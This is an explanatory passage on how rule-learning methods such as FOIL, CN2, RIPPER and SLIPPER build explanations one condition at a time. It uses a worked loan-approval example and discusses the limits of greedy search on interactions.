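# How rule explanations are built one condition at a time: choosing the feature, the threshold and the operator

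## What a rule explanation is and what is chosen at each step

A rule explanation explains a result by listing a few simple tests that all hold at once. A lender could summarise the approvals of a credit-scoring model as "if debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38, then yes", and a loan officer could check that rule against an application without knowing how the model works. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck, 2023) traces programs that learn rules from data back to Michalski's AQ of 1969. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the earliest methods for extracting rules from neural networks to 1988.

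Many of these methods build a rule one condition at a time, so the finished explanation depends on which features they test, where they set each threshold, which side of the threshold satisfies the condition, and when they stop adding conditions.

### Conditions and rules

Take ten loan applicants, with income in thousands and debt in percent, and the decisions of a model that scored them.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Job | Model's decision |
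|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 10 | salaried | no |
| 2 | 28 | 45 | self-employed | no |
| 3 | 35 | 15 | salaried | no |
| 4 | 41 | 20 | salaried | yes |
| 5 | 44 | 50 | salaried | no |
| 6 | 52 | 25 | self-employed | yes |
| 7 | 58 | 30 | salaried | yes |
| 8 | 63 | 55 | self-employed | no |
| 9 | 70 | 35 | salaried | yes |
| 10 | 85 | 60 | salaried | no |

A condition is one test of the form feature, operator, value, such as "income ≥ 38" or "job = salaried". Huynh and colleagues call conditions selectors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, call them predicates, and Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024), in *DISCRET*, call them literals. A conjunctive rule joins conditions with "and", so it applies to a case only when every condition holds. While a method is building a rule, the conditions it has chosen so far form a partial rule. The partial rule starts empty, and an empty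 rule applies to every case because it has no conditions to fail.

Coverage is the share of cases that satisfy a rule. Precision is the share of those covered cases that have the rule's outcome. The rule "debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38" covers applicants 4, 6, 7 and 9, so its coverage is 40 percent, and the model approved all four, so its precision for "yes" is 100 percent. The rule also happens to catch every approval, which is a separate merit. A rule that covered applicant 9 alone would have perfect precision too. (The vocabulary varies here as well. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* treats "support" as another word for coverage, and "accuracy" or "confidence" as other words for precision.)

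Ribeiro and colleagues define the same two quantities as probabilities. Let f be the model, x the case that needs explaining, A the rule, and z a new case from some distribution D. Then

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Counting rows in a table is the special case where D contains only those rows. With a wider D, a method can generate any number of new cases and run the model on each.

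### Boxes and tree paths

A conjunctive rule on numeric features defines a box, which is a rectangle for two features and a hyperrectangle for more. Bach (2024), in *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions*, gives every feature a lower and an upper bound. A case belongs to the group if each of its values lies between the bounds for that feature, and an infinite bound leaves that side unrestricted. One of Bach's examples limits the first feature to the range 3.0 to 5.1 and the second to 1.0 to 1.8, which makes four conditions. Bounds on only one of the two features can still include all the target cases, but they also include more of the other cases.

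The loan rule has only two finite bounds, so its box is open on two sides. It covers incomes of 38 or more and debts of 40 or less. The same four of the ten applicants would fall inside if the income bound were anywhere above 35 and up to 41, and the debt bound anywhere from 35 to just under 50.

A single box cannot always separate the approved applicants from the declined ones. Suppose the model had also approved applicant 1. Any conjunction that covers applicants 1 and 4 also covers applicant 3, whom the model declined, because applicant 3 is salaried like both of them and has income and debt between theirs. Separating the approvals would take two rules joined by "or". *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (2026) notes that most methods for finding notable groups in data use only one conjunction because searching over unions of rules takes so much computation, and that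 a single conjunction will in general miss the best group.

Boxes can also only approximate slanted boundaries. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, give the example of a cup of water that is liquid when the room temperature plus the heater's contribution is between 0 and 100 degrees. That test adds two features, so it marks out a diagonal band. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class such tests as oblique rules, separate from ordinary rules with one feature per condition.

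Decision trees contain conjunctive rules ready-made. A tree passes each case from a root through a series of tests down to a leaf, which holds a prediction. The path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction of the tests along it, and State and colleagues take the path that a case follows as the explanation of the tree's prediction for that case. A tree that tests debt ≤ 40 first, and then income ≥ 38 for those who pass, reproduces all ten loan decisions with three leaves:

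- debt > 40: no (applicants 2, 5, 8 and 10)
- debt ≤ 40 and income < 38: no (applicants 1 and 3)
- debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38: yes (applicants 4, 6, 7 and 9)

A path can include conditions that the prediction doesn't need. Applicant 1's path to "no" is debt ≤ 40 and income < 38, but this tree declines everyone with an income below 38, whatever their debt, so the income condition is enough on its own. Researchers in formal explanation therefore look for what State and colleagues describe as sufficient reasons, which are sets of feature values that guarantee the prediction regardless of the other features, with no unnecessary values.

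### One prediction, a whole model, or recorded labels

The rule "if debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38, then yes" could be meant to explain one decision, the model in general, or outcomes in a dataset with no model involved.

A local explanation concerns one prediction. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines it as a simple model that has low error within a fixed distance of one case, and defines a global explanation as a simple model that stays close to the original over the whole region of inputs relevant to the task. Local rules can differ widely between cases. Ribeiro and colleagues explained individual predictions about Lending Club loans made by a model of 400 boosted trees (trees trained in sequence to improve on one another). One rule for a bad loan required only a credit score of at most 649. A rule for a good loan required a score between 649 and 699 and a loan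 amount between $5,400 and $10,000. A very low or very high score was enough by itself, while the loan amount mattered for scores in between.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) quantifies the difference between local and global explanations that name a set of features without thresholds. The local relevance of a feature set is the probability that a random case with the same values on those features gets the same prediction as the case in question. Global relevance is the average of that probability over all cases.

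A feature that fully explains one decision may explain the model as a whole poorly. Suppose we split income in the loan table at 38 and debt at 40, and draw the random cases from the table's ten rows. The local relevance of income is 1 for applicant 1, who has a low income, because the model declined all three low-income applicants. For applicant 7, who has a high income, it is 4/7. Averaged over all ten applicants, the relevance is 0.66 for income alone, 0.73 for debt alone and 1 for the two together.

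Rules about recorded labels don't need a model. Bach's boxes describe where a class is concentrated in a table, a task that researchers call subgroup discovery. Such a rule can have the same wording as a rule about a model but a different meaning. The last column of the loan table records what the model did. If it recorded who repaid instead, the same rule would describe borrowers, and it could be true of them but false of the model. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore measure accuracy, which compares a rule's outcome with the true label, separately from fidelity, which compares it with the network's prediction.

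Fidelity matters most when a simple model stands in for a complicated one. State and colleagues allow a decision tree to be the model under study, a global surrogate for another model, or a local surrogate around one case. They accept a surrogate's rules as explanations only on the assumption that its fidelity is high. Huynh and colleagues doubt whether local surrogates provide valid explanations, because they typically do not match the underlying model perfectly even in their own neighbourhood. That worry seems fair, but it applies less to a rule whose precision comes from querying the model itself.

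The search procedure hardly changes with the target. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) present *Divisi*, a tool for exploring subgroups of a dataset, in which the outcome column can hold true labels, predictions or the model's mistakes. They trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and searched for groups where it often errs. One rule picks out people who are married to a civilian spouse and have no capital gains or losses. It covers 38 percent of the data, and the model errs on 25.3 percent of those people. This 25.3 percent is the rule's precision. It is low, but precision has to be judged against how common the outcome is overall, and the model errs on only 11.6 percent of the whole evaluation set, so the rule locates a real weakness.

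### How many rules there are

The most direct way to find the best rule is to score every possible rule. For features with two values, *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) gives the number of conjunctions of p conditions over d features as C(d, p) · 2^p, because there are C(d, p) ways to pick the p features and each picked feature takes one of two values. Sivaraman and colleagues note that 100 such features yield over 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions.

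Numeric features are worse. With 10 thresholds and two operators, each feature offers 20 possible conditions where a two-valued feature offers 2. For 25 features and six conditions on six different features, the count is

C(25, 6) · 20^6 = 177,100 · 64,000,000 ≈ 11.3 trillion.

A computer that scored a million rules a second would need about 131 days to score them all. Allowing two conditions on the same feature, as a closed interval requires, raises the maximum number of rules to about 21 trillion, though some of these are redundant or contradictory. Problems of this size occur in practice. One dataset that Wu and colleagues use, on premature infants, has 25 features, and they tried rules of two, four and six conditions.

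Building a rule one condition at a time takes far fewer evaluations than checking every possible rule. With 25 features and 20 possible conditions for each, the first step has 500 candidates. Each later step has 20 fewer because another feature has been used, so building a six-condition rule takes 2,700 evaluations. Huynh and colleagues make this comparison for their own algorithm, which looks for a rule around one training example at a time. The example supplies the value in each condition, so the algorithm only chooses which of m attributes to include. There are 2^m possible rules, but growing a rule of k conditions takes roughly m·k evaluations. For 25 attributes and six conditions, that means 135 evaluations, compared with 33.5 million possible rules.

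A search that examines 2,700 rules out of trillions is not guaranteed to find the best one. Bach compared quick heuristic searches with a general-purpose solver on 27 classification datasets. The heuristics found groups of similar quality, and the solver was 10 to 100 times slower. On held-out data the heuristics sometimes did better because they overfitted less. But for neural networks, Koriche and Bounia report that their own method found the best feature set more often than a one-at-a-time baseline did, especially for larger sets. Stepwise building looks like a good tradeoff on ordinary tables, but a riskier one where features matter only in combination.

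Short rules are also easier to understand. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research in which people could handle only about four or five interacting variables, so six conditions are already a lot to follow. Stopping earlier may lose little, because in Bach's experiments descriptions with only a few features kept relatively high quality, and each further feature added less.

### One step as a decision

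At each step, given the partial rule, the method either chooses a feature, a value and an operator for the next condition or stops. Wu and colleagues describe this in terms of reinforcement learning, a way of training programs through rewards. The state is the case being explained plus the conditions chosen so far, and the action is the next condition. The method can choose greedily, taking the condition with the highest immediate score, or it can use a policy, a trained function that scores possible next conditions based on the case and the partial rule.

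For the loan rule, the sequence could run as follows.

| Partial rule | Applicants covered | Coverage | Precision for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | all ten | 10/10 | 4/10 |
| debt ≤ 40 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 6/10 | 4/6 |
| debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38 | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 4/10 | 4/4 |

If the rule started with income ≥ 38, it would cover seven applicants at a precision of 4/7, and adding the debt condition would then lead to the same rule. Six conditions can be added in 720 different orders. Coverage never rises as conditions are added, because a new condition can only exclude cases. Precision can rise or fall. Adding "job = self-employed" to "income ≥ 38" leaves applicants 6 and 8, one approved and one declined, and precision drops from 57 to 50 percent.

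A method need not choose the feature, threshold and operator all at once. Wu and colleagues' system picks a feature, then a threshold, and the operator follows from the case's own value. Ribeiro and colleagues instead compare whole conditions. PRIM, a method that Bach describes, starts from a box around all the data and tries removing a fixed fraction of the remaining cases from the low or high end of each feature, so the threshold follows from the data once the feature and side are given.

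Methods also differ in when they stop. Huynh and colleagues stop growing a rule when no further condition improves its score. Ribeiro and colleagues stop once they are confident that precision has reached a target, 0.95 in their experiments. Wu and colleagues set the number of conditions beforehand. Their system estimates how much a treatment would help a person by comparing the treated and untreated people the rule covers. It therefore stops early if the next condition would leave either group empty. On the loan table, a target of 0.95 would end the search after two conditions. A fixed length of six would add four more conditions to a rule that already has perfect precision, and each could only exclude approved applicants or change nothing.

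## Growing a rule by adding the best next condition

Adding the best-scoring condition at each step produces one rule, which seldom covers every case with the outcome. Rule learners therefore usually grow a rule, remove the cases it covers, and repeat the search on the cases that remain. This loop is called sequential covering, or separate-and-conquer.

On the loan table, "debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38" covers all four approvals, so the loop would end after one rule. If the model had also approved applicant 1, the loop would need a second pass. Removing applicants 4, 6, 7 and 9 would leave applicant 1 as the only approval among the six remaining cases, and a second rule such as "income ≤ 25" would cover it.

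*RIFF* (2024), which describes a rule learner for fraud detection, contrasts covering with the divide-and-conquer method of decision trees. A tree splits the cases and continues with both parts, while a covering learner continues only with the cases that satisfy the new condition and leaves the others for later rules. The covering learner can therefore choose each condition to suit one rule, whereas the test at the top of a tree appears in every path.

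When a learner removes the cases each rule covers before growing the next, a later rule may be reliable only for the cases that remain. A learner might produce the list "if debt > 40 then no; otherwise, if income ≥ 38 then yes". The second rule is right about every applicant who reaches it, but its precision over all applicants is only 4/7. Clark and Boswell's *Rule Induction with CN2* gives the example "if legs = two then class = human", which works only because an earlier rule has already covered the birds. They changed the learner CN2 to handle one class at a time and remove only the covered cases of that class, so that every rule is tested against all the counterexamples. Across 12 datasets, these unordered rules were on average 2 percentage points more accurate than the ordered ones, but the rule sets were about twice as large. For explanation, the extra size seems acceptable because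 a reader can check one rule without reading the others.

### FOIL's gain on the loan table

Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, introduced FOIL, a covering learner whose score many later systems borrowed. FOIL can learn from relations, such as which nodes of a network link to which, but the score works equally well on an ordinary table. Suppose the partial rule covers p₀ cases with the outcome (positives) and n₀ without it (negatives), and that p₁ and n₁ remain after adding a condition. Then

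I(p, n) = −log₂( p / (p + n) )

Gain = p₁ · ( I(p₀, n₀) − I(p₁, n₁) )

I is the number of bits needed to signal that a covered case is positive. It is 1 when half the covered cases are positive and 0 when all of them are. The gain is how much the new condition reduces I, multiplied by the number of positive cases the rule still covers. A condition scores well if it raises precision and keeps most of the positives.

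| Partial rule | Condition to add | Approved / covered | Bits before | Bits after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | debt ≤ 40 | 4/6 | 1.32 | 0.58 | 2.95 |
| empty | income ≥ 38 | 4/7 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 2.06 |
| empty | job = salaried | 3/7 | 1.32 | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| debt ≤ 40 | income ≥ 38 | 4/4 | 0.58 | 0 | 2.34 |
| debt ≤ 40 | job = salaried | 3/5 | 0.58 | 0.74 | −0.46 |

FOIL would add the debt condition first and the income condition second. The rule would then be complete because it covers no declined applicant. The job condition has a negative gain at the second step because it lowers precision.

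The formula also limits how much a condition can gain. After "debt ≤ 40", a condition that keeps only three approvals can gain at most 3 × 0.58, or about 1.75, however many declined applicants it excludes. Neither it nor any narrower version of it can beat the income condition. Quinlan used a bound of this kind to skip large parts of the search.

There is a tie in this example, though. If the learner may use any debt value in the table as a threshold, "debt ≥ 20" also leaves exactly applicants 4, 6, 7 and 9 and gains 2.34. The resulting rule would approve people for having debts between 20 and 40 percent. The ten rows give no basis for choosing between the two rules, although a loan officer would find it very odd to require a minimum debt.

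### CN2's beam and its significance test

*The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) introduced CN2, which uses beam search to extend several partial rules at once, whereas FOIL extends only one. CN2 starts from the empty rule. At each step, it extends every rule in the beam with each possible condition in turn, scores the results and keeps the best few (15 in the paper's experiments). It also records the best rule found so far, whatever its length. With a beam of one, CN2 would behave like a decision tree growing a single branch.

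The original CN2 scored a rule by entropy, −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of covered cases in class i. Lower is better. Entropy doesn't use a target class, so a rule that covers only one class scores 0, whichever class it is. On the loan table, the single condition "debt > 40" covers four applicants, all declined, so it scores 0 and CN2 would start with a rule for "no".

CN2 also tests whether a rule's class mix could be due to chance. It compares fᵢ, the number of covered cases in class i, with eᵢ, the number expected if the rule had picked the same number of cases at random:

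2 · Σ fᵢ · ln( fᵢ / eᵢ )

For two classes, the result has to exceed about 3.8 to pass at the 95 percent level and about 6.6 at the 99 percent level. "Debt > 40" scores 4.1, so it passes at 95 percent and fails at 99. "Debt ≤ 40 and income ≥ 38" scores 7.3, because four approvals out of four are more surprising than four refusals when only 40 percent of applicants were approved. Changing the threshold would therefore change which rule CN2 finds first. (With ten cases the test is only a rough guide.)

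The partial rule "debt ≤ 40" scores only 1.7, which fails the test. In Clark and Niblett's pseudocode, a rule must pass the test only to become the best rule so far, so a partial rule that fails can stay in the beam. If CN2 discarded every rule that failed, it would lose this one and might never find the good rule built by adding conditions to it.

Their experiments on medical data suggest that the test removes a lot of useless detail. They compared CN2 with AQR, their reconstruction of Michalski's older AQ method, which keeps adding conditions until its rules have as few counterexamples as possible. To predict whether breast cancer would return, AQR used 208 conditions and was right 72 percent of the time. CN2 at the 99 percent level used 4 conditions and was right 71 percent of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. On lymphography data, CN2 was also more accurate.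 It was right 82 percent of the time with 12 conditions, while AQR was right 76 percent of the time with 76 conditions.

### Why precision alone picks tiny rules

Ranking rules by precision alone ignores how many cases they cover. After "debt ≤ 40", adding "income ≥ 70" leaves only applicant 9, for a precision of 1/1, which ties with "income ≥ 38" at 4/4. FOIL's gain is 0.58 for the first condition and 2.34 for the second, because it multiplies the increase in log precision by the number of positives the rule still covers.

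In larger data the problem gets worse. There are many very specific rules, and some of them will cover a handful of cases of one class by luck. Clark and Boswell show that entropy has the same weakness and that a significance test only partly cures it. They take two equally common classes and three rules, and propose the Laplace estimate as a better score:

Laplace = (covered cases of the predicted class + 1) / (all covered cases + number of classes)

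| Cases covered (predicted class, other class) | Precision | Significance score | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1 | 99.9% | 1,372 | 99.8% |
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 1.4 | 66.7% |

The rule with 1,000 correct cases is the one to trust. A significance test at the 99 percent level rejects the one-case rule, but the five-case rule just passes and is then chosen over the 1,000-case rule because its precision is higher. A stricter test would not solve the problem, because a rule covering slightly more than five cases could just pass it and be chosen instead.

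The Laplace estimate adds one imaginary case of each class to the cases a rule covers. This barely changes the estimate for a rule that covers 1,001 real cases, but it pulls the estimate for a one-case rule most of the way back to 50 percent. Clark and Boswell also give a more general form, the m-estimate, which lets the user choose how many imaginary cases to add and divides them among the classes in proportion to how common each class is.

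Switching CN2 from entropy to Laplace raised its accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points across the 12 datasets. It also changed the effect of the significance test. A stricter test pushed CN2 towards more general rules when it used entropy. With Laplace, CN2 first found much the same rules however strict the test was, and a stricter test only made it stop sooner, which slightly lowered its accuracy.

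### When to stop, and what to cut

A learner that adds conditions until no counterexamples remain will also fit errors in the data. To avoid this, it can stop adding conditions earlier, or it can add too many and then remove some.

FOIL stops early, on the principle that a rule should not take more bits to write down than a plain list of the positives it covers. For p positives among N cases, Quinlan puts the length of that list at

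log₂ N + log₂ C(N, p)

where C(N, p) is the number of ways to choose p cases from N. For the four approvals among ten applicants it comes to about 11 bits. If the loan table offered 20 possible conditions, naming one would take log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and naming two would take 7.6, after a deduction of 1 bit because their order doesn't matter. The two-condition loan rule fits within the limit. A two-condition rule for applicant 9 alone does not, because listing that one applicant takes only 6.6 bits. The length limit thus works against tiny rules as well.

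When the limit prevents FOIL from adding more conditions, it keeps the unfinished rule if the rule is at least 85 percent accurate. Quinlan tested this on the task of recognising illegal positions in a chess endgame. Illegal positions had no simple exact definition in terms of the available relations, but FOIL's approximate rules correctly classified 92.5 percent of new positions after 100 examples and 99.4 percent after 1,000.

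Greedy choices can also leave a rule with a condition that becomes useless or harmful once later ones are added. When FOIL was learning how to join two lists, it began one rule with a condition that limited the rule to cases where the first list had exactly two elements. After FOIL had added the other conditions, a clean-up step removed this one, which made the rule fully general. The clean-up step deletes a condition only if the rule then covers every positive example it covered before and no additional negative ones.

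The alternative is to grow too much and then prune, which requires fresh data to judge the cuts. Early versions grew a whole set of overfitted rules before pruning any of them, and Fürnkranz points out that they wasted a lot of work on rules and conditions they later deleted. Fürnkranz and Widmer developed IREP, which prunes each rule as soon as it has grown. Cohen (1995) turned IREP into RIPPER, probably the best known of these learners, in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*.

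RIPPER randomly puts about two thirds of the remaining cases into a growing set and the rest into a pruning set. It adds the condition with the highest FOIL gain until the rule covers no negatives in the growing set. Then it considers deleting the last condition, the last two, and so on, and keeps the version with the highest value of

(p − n) / (p + n)

on the pruning set, where p and n are the positives and negatives that the rule covers there. Because it cuts only from the end, RIPPER can't drop a poor first condition at this stage and keep a good second one, as FOIL's clean-up can.

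Cohen chose this formula to replace IREP's, which depended only on p − n once the pruning set was fixed. IREP's formula ranked a rule covering 2,000 positives and 1,000 negatives above one covering 1,000 positives and 1 negative, because p − n is 1,000 for the first and 999 for the second. The new formula gives them scores of 0.33 and 0.998, which reverses the ranking. It equals 2 × precision − 1, so it ranks rules exactly as precision does. Ranking by precision is less dangerous during pruning than during growth, because the learner compares a few shortened versions of one rule on cases it did not use to grow that rule.

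Rules that cover few cases still make it hard to decide when to stop adding rules. IREP stops at the first rule whose error on the pruning set exceeds 50 percent. Cohen found that it often stopped too soon, because the error estimate for a rule that covers few cases can easily be too high by chance. RIPPER instead counts the bits needed to encode the rules and their exceptions. It stops when the total is more than 64 bits above the lowest total so far, then deletes any rule whose removal reduces the total.

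Cohen compared these learners on 37 benchmark problems with C4.5rules, which derives its rules from a decision tree. IREP's error rate was about 13 percent higher on average, leaving out one extreme case, and the new pruning score and stopping test together reduced the gap to 6 percent. RIPPER also revises its finished rules in a final pass, which Huynh and colleagues call very effective but rather computationally intensive. The complete system matched or beat C4.5rules on 22 of the 37 problems. The main attraction was speed. IREP processed 500,000 artificial cases in about seven minutes, while Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would have needed 79 years of computing time.

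### SLIPPER: reweighting cases instead of removing them

Each rule in a covering loop leaves fewer cases for the next one to learn from. Huynh and colleagues avoid this by growing rules around single training examples, then pooling and filtering those rules. A faster variant grows a new rule only for an example that the current rules do not classify correctly. SLIPPER, the learner in Cohen and Singer's *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* (1999), also avoids it by keeping every case and lowering the weight of those that its rules already get right.

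SLIPPER builds its rules by boosting, so each new rule concentrates on the cases that the earlier ones handled badly. All cases start with equal weights that sum to 1. Let p be the total weight of the positives that a rule covers and q the total weight of the negatives. The rule casts a vote of strength C for "yes" on every case it covers. SLIPPER then multiplies the weight of each covered positive by e^(−C) and that of each covered negative by e^C. The new weights add up to

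Z = (1 − p − q) + p · e^(−C) + q · e^C

Boosting theory recommends making Z as small as possible in each round, because this drives down the training error. The best vote is C = ½ ln(p/q), and putting it back into the formula gives

Z = 1 − (√p − √q)²

Since SLIPPER accepts only rules with more positive than negative weight, the best rule is the one with the largest √p − √q. On the loan table, each applicant starts with a weight of 0.1. "Debt ≤ 40" has p = 0.4 and q = 0.2 and scores 0.19, while "income ≥ 38" scores 0.08. Together they score 0.63. SLIPPER therefore adds the debt condition first and the income condition second, the same order as with FOIL's gain.

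The finished rule has q = 0, which would make its vote infinite, so Cohen and Singer add 1/(2N) to both weights when they calculate the vote, where N is the number of cases. For ten applicants this gives C = ½ ln(0.45/0.05), or 1.10, which divides the weights of the four covered approvals by three. After rescaling for the next round, each of these approvals has 4.5 percent of the total weight and each declined applicant has 13.6 percent.

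SLIPPER grows and prunes each rule on separate parts of the data, as RIPPER does, and derives both the growing and pruning scores from Z. It uses cross-validation (repeated tests on held-out parts of the training data) to set the number of rounds, up to 100. All its rules vote "yes" except one default rule, which covers everything and votes "no", and the sign of the total vote decides the prediction. Only the rules that cover a case affect its prediction, which makes the prediction fairly easy to trace. But a case that satisfies a "yes" rule can still get a "no", because the default rule can outvote it.

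Cohen and Singer tested SLIPPER on 32 problems. Its error rate was lower than RIPPER's on 20 of them and lower than that of C4.5rules on 22. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) compared reweighting with covering on seven tabular datasets. With 100 training cases, the average error was 26.2 percent for reweighting and 26.7 percent for covering. With 2,000 cases, it was 21.3 percent and 22.6 percent. The two learners also used different growth scores, so the comparison favours SLIPPER's approach as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of removing cases.

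### Extending a rule and choosing a finished one

Most rule learners use the same score to choose the next condition and to pick the best finished rule. Stecher, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Separating Rule Refinement and Rule Selection Heuristics in Inductive Rule Learning*, argue that these two tasks need different scores.

Suppose there are 100 cases, half of them positive, and two possible first conditions. Condition A keeps all 50 positives and 30 of the negatives. Condition B keeps 5 positives and no negatives. B is the better finished rule on the Laplace estimate, at 0.86 against 0.62, but A looks much more promising as a first step. A excludes 20 negatives without losing any positives, and later conditions can exclude the other 30. B loses 45 positives that no later condition in the same rule can bring back. FOIL's gain is 16.1 for A and 5 for B, so here it is a better measure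 for growing the rule than the Laplace estimate.

Stecher and colleagues propose scoring extensions in an "inverted" coverage space, which amounts to judging a condition by the cases it excludes. All 20 cases that A excludes are negatives, compared with 50 of the 95 that B excludes.

Janssen and Fürnkranz, in *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics*, tuned five families of scores and found that avoiding negatives should count for more than covering many positives. They suggest this is probably because later rules can make up for missing coverage. That reasoning makes sense for a set of rules, but it is weaker when the explanation is a single rule, because no later rule can cover the remaining positives.

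Separate scores for growing and accepting rules can also conflict. Kumar and colleagues had a covering learner that grew rules by a FOIL-style gain, pruned them, and accepted a rule only if it covered more positives than negatives. In 50 of 440 development runs, it produced no rules. They changed the growth score to p − q + 1, to match the acceptance test, and made the pruning step keep only versions that would pass. Only one run then ended without rules, and the average error fell from 23.8 to 23.0 percent. But the revised learner did better in 206 runs and worse in 186, and at the largest training size its error rose from 21.2 to 22.5 percent. So a growth score should differ from the final one where the two jobs differ, but it still has to lead to rules that the final test will accept.

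### How the old methods compare in 2026

Kumar and colleagues wanted a strong base for CLIPPER, a learner in which a language model writes each rule, so they first compared 12 interpretable learners on eight tabular datasets. The tasks included predicting income, reoffending, strokes and whether customers would leave a company. The comparison took 4,510 runs, with up to five training sizes and ten random seeds. They name SLIPPER as the strongest baseline, followed by CORELS, which searches for the best ordered list of rules from a fixed stock of conditions rather than building its rules greedily.

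The average test errors at two training sizes show how close the contest was.

| Method | 250 training cases, eight datasets | 1,200 training cases, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit (rules combined with a linear model) | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Boosted stumps (many one-test trees) | 22.4% | 21.7% |
| SLIPPER | 23.1% | 22.0% |
| CORELS | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 24.4% | 22.0% |
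| TAO tree (a single tree) | 25.0% | 22.3% |
| Greedy rule list | 25.1% | 24.2% |
| SkopeRules | 30.9% | 28.0% |

SLIPPER ranks first among the rule learners, but RuleFit and boosted stumps have slightly lower errors with both 250 and 1,200 cases. Kumar and colleagues class those two as ensembles, although SLIPPER also adds up weighted votes. CORELS's second place is less certain. With 1,200 cases, the single TAO tree does better than CORELS. With 250 cases, CORELS trails SLIPPER mainly because of one dataset, which covers whether students go to college. Without that dataset, the gap shrinks from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.3.

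The results also depend on the settings, which were mostly defaults. CORELS used numeric features cut into four ranges and allowed at most two conditions per rule, while SLIPPER could choose thresholds from the data and tune its number of rounds. Cohen, who designed RIPPER and SLIPPER, is also one of the comparison's three authors, and they used their own new version of SLIPPER. Another public version failed in 50 of its 380 runs. Even so, SLIPPER, a greedy search from 1999, comes within about a percentage point of the best methods in the table, using an average of nine rules with 2,000 training cases.

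## When no single condition looks useful

Greedy rule building relies on each useful condition raising the score when the learner adds it. Suppose a lender's model approves salaried applicants for long loans and self-employed applicants for short ones, and declines everyone else.

| Job | Loan term | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| salaried | long | yes |
| salaried | short | no |
| self-employed | long | no |
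| self-employed | short | yes |

The model approves half of these applicants. Any single condition, such as "job = salaried", covers one approved and one declined applicant, so its precision is also 50 percent, its FOIL gain is 0, and CN2's entropy doesn't improve. Yet "job = salaried and term = long" has a precision of 100 percent. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, because the model approves an applicant when exactly one of the statements "job = salaried" and "term = short" is true.

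With only two features, a learner could pick its first condition at random and still reach a perfect rule at the second step, provided it did not stop for lack of improvement. This becomes unreliable when the data also contain irrelevant features. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and 100 two-valued features, of which only job and term matter. Each condition covers about 500 applicants, and its precision will typically differ from 50 percent by about 2 percentage points by chance. The most precise of the 200 conditions will reach about 56 percent. Every feature is equally likely to supply that condition, so the chance that it involves job or term is about 2 in 100. More data would shrink the chance differences but would not make job or term stand out.

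The failure is complete only when the data are balanced. If 70 percent of applicants were salaried and half of all loans were long regardless of the applicant's job, "term = long" would have a precision of 70 percent. A greedy learner would choose it first and then find the job condition.

### How much data a greedy tree would need

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved how badly greedy trees can do on exclusive-or. They assume d features, each equal to +1 or −1, with every combination equally likely. The outcome is x₁·x₂, possibly with random noise added. They define a greedy tree as one that scores each feature separately at every split, using only that feature's values and the outcomes of the cases that have reached that split. This includes CART, the standard algorithm for growing trees,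 with any stopping or pruning rule.

Choose any δ between 0 and 1. If the number of training cases n satisfies

n ≤ 2^(δ(d − 1)/2 − 2)

then the tree's expected squared error is at least (1 − δ) times the variance of x₁·x₂. A tree that made no splits and always predicted the true average would have an error equal to the whole variance.

With 101 features and δ = 0.5, the limit is 2²³, or about 8.4 million cases. Even with that much data, a greedy tree removes, on average, at most half the error of a constant guess. At this δ, every four more features double the limit. The data do contain the pattern, because Tan and colleagues also show that an exhaustive search over trees of limited depth needs a number of cases that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

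If neither relevant feature appears on the path a case takes down the tree, the prediction for that case can't depend on them, so the expected error is at least the whole variance. The remaining step in the proof is to show that many paths include neither feature.

Suppose we delete feature 1. Feature 2 gives no information about the outcome by itself, so all 100 remaining features are equally useless and a greedy tree picks among them in random order. Each split roughly halves the cases, so a path can have only so many splits. For n = 8.4 million cases, the proof bounds the average at log₂ n + 2 = 25 splits, so the chance that feature 2 is among them is at most 25/100. The same holds for feature 1 if we delete feature 2 instead.

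Now we restore both features. Each feature's score doesn't depend on the other features, so the tree makes the same choices as the trees grown on the reduced data until it picks feature 1 or feature 2. The chance that it picks either one on this path is therefore at most 25/100 + 25/100, or 50 percent.

The theorem matters mainly for tables with very many features. With 25 features and δ = 0.5, the limit is only 16 cases. The theorem is also weaker for random forests, which average many trees. With 101 features and no noise, it guarantees the same loss of half the variance only up to about 1,450 cases. It assumes uniform two-valued features, which Tan and colleagues concede are unlikely to describe any real dataset. The theorem is about trees, but its argument should largely carry over to rule learners, since a tree path is a conjunctive rule and scores such as FOIL's gain also measure one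 feature at a time.

### Which interactions greedy search can find

A greedy learner can find an interaction if the features involved become detectable one after another. Tan and colleagues make this precise with the merged-staircase property, which Abbe and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study neural networks. If features are coded +1 and −1, we can write any outcome that depends on them as a sum of products of those features. The property holds if we can order the products so that each contains at most one feature that did not appear in the earlier ones.

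| Outcome | Staircase property | Reason |
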